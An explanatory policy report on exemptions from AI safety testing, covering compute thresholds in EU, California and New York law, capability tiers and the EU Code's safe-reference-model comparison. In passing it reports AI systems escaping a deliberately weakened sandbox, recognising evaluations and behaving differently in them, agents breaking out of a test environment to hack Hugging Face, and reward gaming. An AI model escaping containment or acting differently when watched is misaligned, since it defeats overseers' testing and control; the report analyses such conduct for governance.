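# Exemptions from AI safety evaluation: grounds, evidence and expiry

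## What an exemption is and what it assumes

A safety evaluation tests an AI model, or a product built on one, for dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or weak safeguards. Developers run many of these tests before a release, and government institutes and independent groups run others. A thorough evaluation takes weeks and needs specialists in fields such as virology and computer security. Meanwhile, developers keep changing their models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update to ChatGPT, the company had revised the outgoing model in May and again in June.

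Laws, voluntary codes and company policies excuse some models from some tests. An exemption is a decision, under a rule or policy, that allows someone to skip all or part of an evaluation they could have done. A full evaluation is the most thorough assessment that the rule or policy requires. A light evaluation is a cheap, usually automated set of tests that helps decide whether a full one is needed.

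### What evaluators test

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) makes the usual distinction between capabilities, which are what a model can do, and propensities, which are how it tends to behave. A capability test might measure whether a model can break into a computer network or help a novice grow a pathogen. A propensity test might measure how often the model deceives its user or ignores a restriction in order to finish a task. Evaluators also test safeguards, which are measures to prevent people from misusing a capability. These include training a model to refuse certain requests and using classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and block some of them. Evaluators test safeguards with prompts designed to get around them, much as a criminal would.

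Capabilities and tendencies can move in opposite directions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding software flaws. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Testers would have ranked the newest model as the most dangerous of the three if they had measured only capability, and as the safest if they had measured only this tendency.

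### Why a result belongs to one configuration

A model in the narrow sense is a set of weights, the numbers that training produces. Users always interact with weights combined with written instructions, tools such as a web browser, a setting for how long the model reasons, and safeguards. Nearly all useful safety tests observe behaviour, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out, because researchers do not yet understand the insides of models well enough to judge safety from them. A test result therefore describes the combination the testers ran.

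In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security professionals and infrastructure providers. In trials where nobody tried to evade Fable 5's classifiers, they kept it from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. Anthropic said that Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would have learned about the classifiers but very little about what the model could do without them.

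OpenAI measured the August models' safety at the lowest reasoning effort, which covers most use, and their capabilities at the highest. Both choices are defensible, but neither set of scores covers a user who turns the effort up and then asks for something harmful. Sometimes the tested model also differs from the released one. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the independent evaluator METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic shipped.

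Four terms keep these cases apart:

- A model is the thing a developer names and releases, with its weights at the core.
- A version is that model as it stood at one time, for instance before or after an update.
- A variant is a member of a model family that differs from its relatives in size, fine-tuning (further training for a purpose), compression, tools, instructions or safeguards.
- A deployed system is everything that answers the user. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead, so the deployed system contained at least two models.

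Developers use the words more loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces a "family" of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in capability and cost. Elsewhere a family may mean models that share a base model or a line of training, and an argument that holds for one sense can fail for another. One name can also refer to different versions of a model. In August 2026 "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one version in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Versions that share a name can behave differently. On a set of deliberately hard prompts about gore, GPT-5.5 Instant stayed within OpenAI's policy 60.4% of the time in its original version, 79.7% after the May update and 82.7% after the June one.

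### Out of scope, exempt, or under a lighter duty

People often use "exempt" for three different legal positions, all of which appear in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

That chapter covers only systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models subject to the Act's strictest duties. A small translation model is out of scope, so its developer has no duties under the chapter and has made no claim about the model's safety.

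An exempted model is still within the scope of the rules, but a particular duty doesn't apply to it because it meets a condition. Under the EU Code, developers must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. This exemption concerns security, but exemptions from testing also involve a duty, a condition, and a factual claim that the model meets the condition. Outsiders can ask for the evidence behind that claim.

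A lighter duty keeps the obligation but requires less to meet it. For example, small and medium-sized companies must still send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, but they may give less detail. If the reduction removes a whole test, it amounts to an exemption from that test.

Exemptions and limits on a law's scope are not perfectly distinct. A scope threshold based on computing power relies on the same guess as an exemption for weak models, that models below the threshold pose little danger. With a scope threshold, though, the legislature makes that guess once for every model, and nobody has to defend it for any particular one.

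### Three grounds

The most intuitive ground for an exemption is that a closely related model has already passed the evaluation. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment, which tests for behaviour such as deception, on Mythos 5. It then stated that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because the underlying model was the same. The EU Code has a more formal rule for comparing a new model with an accepted one.

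A vendor declaration is the developer's own statement that the model meets the condition. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that a regulator assign each system to a tier based partly on the purpose its developer declares, such as education, and then audit the declaration. Under this scheme, a declared purpose cannot place a system in a lower tier than its capabilities indicate. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have given more weight to a developer's certification.

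The third ground is capability tier, meaning that the model is too weak or too ordinary to need the test. Lawmakers often use training compute as the measure. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Companies make finer judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. These trials measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help, and are among the most laborious tests.

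In practice the grounds overlap. For instance, a developer that uses the EU Code's comparison rule must write its own justification, so a family exemption under that rule also relies on the vendor's word.

### The prediction inside every exemption

Anthropic's reason for skipping those trials is that they are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". Any exemption from testing, whatever its grounds, is based on the same prediction that the test would find nothing that matters.

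This is a different claim from "the model is safe", because a dangerous model can deserve an exemption from a particular test if its developer already assumes it has the dangerous capability. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applies protections to match. It says that once such protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. More proof of the capability would not change any decision, so the exemption makes tests of the safeguards more important, since a failure there would change decisions.

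The prediction is hard to make because evaluations exist partly to find things nobody predicted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that unexpected capabilities and propensities often come to light after a system is in use. The EU Code asks for open-ended testing for that reason. Exempting a model from this testing assumes that it has no unexpected capabilities or propensities.

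### When a test is worth its cost

Whether to trust the prediction is a question of expected value. Let p be the chance that the model is unsafe, d the chance that the test detects the problem if it exists, L the loss that detection would avoid, and c the cost of the test. Without the test, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the developer pays c and still suffers the loss when the model is unsafe and the test misses the fault, so the expected total is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The test is the cheaper course when

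p × d × L > c.

Dividing through gives the break-even probability, c / (d × L).

In an invented example, a full evaluation costs $0.5 million, detects a serious fault 60% of the time, and avoids a $100 million loss when it does. The break-even probability that the model is unsafe is 0.5 / (0.6 × 100), or about 0.83%. If the probability is 2%, the test prevents $1.2 million in expected losses and is worth running. At 0.5%, it prevents only $0.3 million, which is less than it costs. A light evaluation that costs $20,000 and catches the fault only 20% of the time pays for itself once the probability exceeds 0.1%. A cheap and fairly poor test can therefore make sense for a model that does not justify an expensive one.

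The rule leaves out false alarms. If the full evaluation wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and each false alarm costs $2 million in delay, the break-even point rises to about 1%.

The least certain input may be d. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss faults. It adds that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did.

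A low d weakens the case for paying for the test, but it also weakens every exemption that rests on an earlier pass. If a parent model had a 5% chance of being unsafe and then passed the hypothetical 60% test, the chance would fall only to about 2.1%, still above the break-even point. Running the same test on a near-identical variant would probably miss the same problem, so the money is better spent on a different test.

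### Why the odds can worsen later

The value of p on the day of the exemption is an estimate for one configuration, based on the evidence then available. The configuration and the evidence can both change. More training, new tools or more computing power per answer can make a model more capable, and other people may alter a model whose weights are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Safeguards also change. The changelog in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records a revised safeguard and the deletion of a footnote about alignment under the earlier one.

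New evidence can raise p even if the model hasn't changed. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. An exemption that relied on the earlier estimate would have lost some of its support.

### Two ways to be wrong

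A needless test uses money, computing power and time. The EU Code suggests that at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and methods. Specialists are also scarce, so testing a harmless model leaves them less time for a worrying one. One exercise for Mythos 5.1 occupied five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, for 16 hours.

The loss from a wrongful exemption, L, is the harm the test would have prevented. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit this harm by adding safeguards or withdrawing access once the fault appears. Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded, so L is larger for an open-weight model and the break-even probability is lower.

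The developer usually pays for the test, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on others. If the developer in the invented example would bear only $10 million of the $100 million loss, its own break-even point is 8.3%, ten times the figure for society as a whole. At any risk between 0.83% and 8.3%, a developer that weighs only its own costs would skip a test that the public would want it to run.

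## Exemption by compute or capability tier

A legal threshold takes part of that choice away from the developer. Legislators pick a measurable property, usually the amount of compute used in training, and set a level above which a set of duties applies. Most such thresholds are technically limits on a law's scope, but in effect they exempt every model below them without anyone having examined it.

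### How developers count operations

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple product:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the weights. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 8.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26 with the same number of weights, the developer would need ten times as much text.

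This covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Most developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. They have to count the operations used in reinforcement learning separately.

A developer chooses the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts, so it can work out which duties it will face under a compute threshold before it spends the money. It can't learn this from a capability test, because there is no model to test yet.

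### The EU's presumption and how to contest it

The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models by capability and uses training compute as a proxy. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because proving this for each model would be slow, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, this total includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

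If a model is above the threshold, its provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) must evaluate it with methods that include adversarial tests, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers. Providers of models below the threshold have only the documentation and copyright duties that apply to ordinary general-purpose models.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. With the notice, the provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission rejects arguments that fall short. Because the legal definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, the natural evidence would be test results well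 below theirs. A provider that used its computing power inefficiently might have a good case, since its model could meet the threshold without matching their capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 sets no such interval for a provider whose arguments against the compute presumption have failed.

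The EU's threshold is a starting point that either side can try to overturn, but this is easier for providers than for the Commission. A provider above the threshold knows its own model and has good reason to contest the classification. Providers below the threshold don't have to notify anyone, so the Commission or its scientists must find the model themselves.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning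 or other material modification. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The bill's sponsors narrowed it after criticism. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's reach by regulation, so California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

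New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day, and Illinois's SB 315 also set a compute threshold for the model and a revenue threshold for the developer. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no revenue threshold. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments added California's $500 million revenue threshold.

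Distillation gives a model abilities that depend partly on the compute used to train another model. A developer might spend 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and then a tenth of that training a small one to imitate it. California's definition does not mention distillation, so on a plain reading the small model falls below the compute threshold, even if it has most of the capabilities that made the large one worth regulating.

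These laws mostly require developers to disclose information. SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, follow it, and disclose the results of its risk assessments, but lets the developer choose the tests. A model below the threshold of 10^26 operations is therefore exempt from disclosure and from the developer's legally binding promises, but only indirectly from testing. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

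### Leading models below California's line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published data on how the company trains its models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, says that many used far fewer.

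Few people had expected this. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Anyone who took that as a forecast would have expected SB 53 to cover the leading Claude models by 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the day of Kaplan's post that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute.

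The effect of SB 53 depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to the model. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, not all, so presumably at least one exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. But nearly every duty in the statute concerns the developer's frontier models, and a Claude model below the threshold isn't one.

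| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Does it reach a model below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No, the framework has to cover only frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers | No |
| Include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
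| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No, unless a frontier model is also involved |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | The duty follows the employer, whatever the size of the model |

Anthropic could thus release a record-setting model in California with no statutory duty to publish a risk assessment for it. The company has kept publishing long system cards, and it is free to apply its framework to every model it makes, though the law doesn't require this. A developer with only sub-threshold models would have no duties under the Act, however large its revenue.

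The statute counts all the compute used to train a model, including compute used to train any earlier foundation model the developer built on. If Anthropic's totals leave out some of that compute, the gap could be smaller and some of the models might be frontier models.

In *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Legislature warns that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Kaplan's disclosure concerns a different gap, involving frontier models from one of the world's largest developers.

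### The Hugging Face case

The compute line may already have mattered in a real incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute line.

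That explanation is incomplete at best. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points to the high threshold for harm. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only with evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at a software company might meet none of these criteria, even if the model had taken 10^27 operations to train. Lowering the compute threshold alone would probably not have made the hack reportable.

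California may change both parts. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents. The state's Government Operations Agency responded on 16 November with a report proposing that licensed auditors test models and that officials be able to order emergency shutdowns. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the proposals have no legal force until the legislature acts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline and mandatory disclosure of the computing power that companies use to automate AI development. It does not list a change to the 10^26 threshold. If lawmakers attach the new duties to the old definition of a frontier model, the audit requirement will not cover most of the 2026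 Claude models, which the current law also leaves out.

### How well compute tracks capability

A compute threshold doesn't account for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers use "effective compute" to mean training compute adjusted for these improvements. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 6.7 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's threshold. After three years it would take about 7.4 × 10^24, and a model with that ability would fall below the EU's threshold too, although it would be just as dangerous.

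Newer product generations do not reliably use more compute either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. Companies had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance and were short of chips.

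One alternative is to measure what pretraining achieves. Pretraining loss is the average penalty a model incurs for failing to predict the next token of text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms and data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use loss to set common limits on development. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on the company's main test text, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8, and linked each step to new abilities.

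Kaplan's post was a reply. He compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built by merging many capability benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The OpenAI models show a wider spread, in the figures that IT之家 gives:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
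| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 22 points. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028, but the score rose by only 10 points. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was clearly more capable. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which can raise capability substantially without changing pretraining loss.

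These comparisons are rough because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and, as Radar Digital adds, the AECI results came from different test set-ups. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the scale can shift even within one company, because changing how a model splits text into tokens changes the score. But the main result doesn't need much precision. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and nobody thinks the two are equally capable.

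A statutory count of operations includes those used in reinforcement learning, but it does not reflect how efficiently a model was trained. Loss reflects efficiency in pretraining but not the effects of reinforcement learning. Neither measure covers the tools a model has or how long it reasons before it answers.

Kaplan also worried that if the law set a threshold for loss, companies could find ways to stay on the right side of it that leave the danger in place. The same problem applies to any single measure with legal consequences. A cap on pretraining might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. He would combine benchmarks of finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors stationed inside the companies.

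Size-based exemptions also rest on the assumption that smaller models behave no worse, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at recognising tests, which may explain part of the trend. Even so, falling below a threshold meant to identify dangerous capabilities is a poor reason to exempt a model from tests of its tendencies.

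### Compute as a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually accept most of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute should be used to decide which models get a closer look but not, by itself, which protections a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, similarly preferred compute to other measures of cost but advised combining it with other metrics for most purposes. Compute is attractive because it is known early, costs almost nothing to calculate, and is hard to reduce without giving something up.

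Suppose, as an invented example, that developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. At the previous section's cost of $0.5 million per full evaluation, testing them all would cost $500 million. If a compute threshold selects 50 models, including 16 of the dangerous ones, testing only those would cost $25 million. Of the 950 models below the threshold, 4 are dangerous, or 0.42%. That is under the break-even point of 0.83%, so skipping their full evaluations makes sense.

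If training then becomes more efficient, so that only 10 of the dangerous models are above the line, the other 10 are among the 950 below it, and the risk there rises to 1.05%. The blanket exemption now costs more than it saves, even though the law has not changed and no developer has cheated. In both years, the $20,000 light evaluation, which breaks even at a risk of 0.1%, would have been worth running on every model below the line. The example favours combining a compute threshold with a cheap capability test for the models below it, rather than exempting those models from all evaluation.

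The obvious fix is to lower the compute threshold. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. McCandlish expects that change to cover more Claude models and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than its rivals, since he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He can't be sure, because companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. That secrecy also weakens the threshold as a filter, because it may be impossible for anyone else to check a number that the developer can easily calculate.

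The opposite worry arises in Europe, which already uses a threshold of 10^25. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice have warned that it may soon cover hundreds of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Many of these would be ordinary by then, and the AI Office would have to assign its scarce specialists to routine files, or to many providers arguing that their models are far from the most advanced.

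Both complaints can be true of a fixed compute threshold. As chips get cheaper, more developers reach the threshold, so it covers more harmless models. It also misses more dangerous ones, because better methods let the best developers build them with less compute. Moving the threshold in either direction makes one of these problems worse.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which keeps the workload manageable, but it makes coverage depend on whichever company has the largest training run. If one developer trained a model with 10^28 operations, every model below 10^27 would become exempt, including models that had worried regulators the year before.

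With a $500 million revenue floor, California could adopt a 10^25 threshold and still deal with only a small group of companies, so the European warning has less force there. But a laboratory with little capital and an efficient, dangerous model would escape the heavier duties. Anthropic's proposal is a reasonable next step for SB 53, but a law without a revenue test should probably keep the 10^25 threshold and provide a quick way to exempt models that plainly trail the leading ones.

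### A tier based on hacking ability

The US federal government has tried a threshold based on capability. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The framework followed in August and covers American companies' closed models (those whose weights stay with the developer) if they have state-of-the-art hacking ability. It excludes open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

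The government has not published the framework's text, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests establish that a model is state of the art, who decides, or what happens to a model that falls just short.

A capability tier avoids the trouble with Kaplan's models. An efficiently trained Claude model that is exceptionally good at breaking into networks would be covered whether it took 10^25 operations or 10^27. But somebody must test a model to learn its tier, so the exemption can spare the government an evaluation but not the developer, and it is only as reliable as the developer's preliminary test. If the developer makes little effort to bring out a model's hacking skills, the model will score low and face lighter requirements.

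There are practical arguments for exempting open-weight models. The scheme depends on developers handing over models before release, and the US government has little to offer Chinese companies in return. If only American open-weight developers took part, they would face a delay that their Chinese competitors avoided. Once the weights are public, government testers can download them without permission. The best open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones by some months, so a tier limited to state-of-the-art models would exclude most of them anyway.

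None of this helps much before release, when a test can do the most good. Because nobody can recall published weights, discovering a problem late is most harmful for the models that the framework exempts.

The argument about Chinese companies also doesn't apply to American ones, which the government could ask to take part. If American open-weight models are exempt, a developer can avoid the tier by publishing its model's weights. A company is unlikely to give away its most valuable product just to avoid a voluntary 30-day review, but the exemption gives a company already undecided about open release the wrong incentive.

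A tier defined by the "state of the art" also shifts as models improve. When a model that is better at hacking appears, last year's best model leaves the tier even though its abilities haven't changed. That may be tolerable if defenders have used the year to fix the flaws the older model could find, but leaving the tier is not evidence that the model has become harmless.

The companies have since made a broader promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November that laboratories had agreed under the "White House Accords" to establish standards and best practices for safety (quoted by thezvi). He describes future standards and does not indicate that the testing scheme now includes open-weight models.

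### Weaker than a model anyone can download

The EU's Code of Practice uses open-weight models as a point of comparison for closed ones. Its security commitment requires developers to protect systemic-risk models against theft and unauthorised access or release. Each developer must state which attackers its defences are meant to withstand, including outside criminals and its own staff.

A developer is exempt from this whole commitment if its model is less capable than at least one downloadable model, on the view that someone who stole the model would gain little. The exemption covers only security, so the developer must still evaluate the model and manage its other risks.

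The waiver depends on how "inferior" is defined, because a model with a lower overall score can still be better at a dangerous task. Suppose a closed model averages 60 on a set of benchmarks and an open one averages 65, but on hacking tasks the closed model scores 80 and the open one 70. Someone who stole the closed model would gain hacking ability that the open model does not provide. The waiver therefore matches its rationale only if the downloadable model is at least as capable in every dangerous field. If the danger lies in combining skills, the same open model should be used in each comparison.

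An intruder might also want to tamper with a model rather than steal it. If someone altered the weights of a weak but widely used model, every customer would be relying on a sabotaged system, and the existence of a better free model wouldn't protect them. The waiver is therefore a poor fit for models that many people depend on, though it suits those whose main risk is misuse after theft.

The exemption also tends to grow with time. Published weights stay in circulation, so the threshold never falls, and each stronger open release lets more closed models qualify. A closed model can come back under the commitment if an update makes it more capable than the best open one. Apart from such updates, the standard of protection depends on what other companies choose to publish. If one of them releases the weights of a dangerous model without adequate testing, developers of weaker closed models can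 stop protecting their own weights.

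## Exemption by comparison with a model already assessed

The security waiver compares a model with any stronger one that the public can download, whether or not anyone has judged the stronger model safe. Appendix 2 of the same chapter of the EU Code sets out a more demanding comparison. A provider can skip outside testing and some reporting for a new model if it looks no more dangerous than an older one that counts as safe. The Code calls the older model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model".

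A provider claims this status separately for each systemic risk, so a model can have it for harmful manipulation but not for large-scale cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for others.

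### What makes a safe reference model

A model usually becomes a reference by going through the Code's full risk assessment. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and starts again. Once the provider has accepted the risks, it sends the AI Office a report. The Office must have received the report, but need not have approved it, before the model can serve as a reference.

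A model also qualifies without any assessment under the Code if it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the publication to 10 July 2025.

On either route, the provider must know the reference model well enough to compare another model with it, including relevant details of the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that providers know their own models this well. It assumes the same about another company's model if the provider has everything it needs to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.

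Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A serious incident could therefore disqualify a model as a reference even if it had passed every test.

### What the new model has to show

The provider first works out how the new model might cause harm. The comparison fails if the provider can reasonably foresee a risk scenario materially different from those for the reference model. Suppose the reference model can only answer questions about biology, while the new model can also operate laboratory equipment. The new model might score no higher on a written test, but it could contribute to an accident or an attack in a way the reference model could not.

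The provider then runs lightweight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability and of the capabilities relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor increase if it doesn't materially raise the risk.

The last condition covers what the benchmarks miss. There must be no known difference between the models in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase. A new model with the same scores but weaker filters against misuse could fail this condition.

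The provider must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference. This seems to conflict with the permission to disregard minor increases, which lets the new model score slightly above the reference, because the margin may require it to score clearly below. The provider can follow both rules by first estimating how large the true difference could be and then judging whether a difference of that size would matter.

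In these comparisons "model" means a single version. A version with extra tools or fewer safeguards therefore needs a comparison of its own.

### What the status waives

The status removes some outside scrutiny and some reporting, but each waiver has its own conditions.

| Duty | When the status waives it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | For each risk where the model has the status | The provider's own evaluations, and an explanation to the AI Office of why no outsider took part |
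| Give outside evaluators free access after release | For each risk where the model has the status | The provider's own monitoring of the model in use |
| Publish a summary of the model's risk report | When the model has the status, though the text is unclear on whether it needs it for every risk | The full report to the AI Office |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | When all the provider's models have the status | The unredacted framework to the AI Office |
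| Update the report every six months, for the provider's most capable models | When the model has the status for every risk the provider has identified | Updates after material changes or incidents |

The access waiver covers more than the public version of the model. A provider without the status must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version and, if available, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The provider must also give them the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, which may be the best way to learn what the model could do if somebody defeated its protections.

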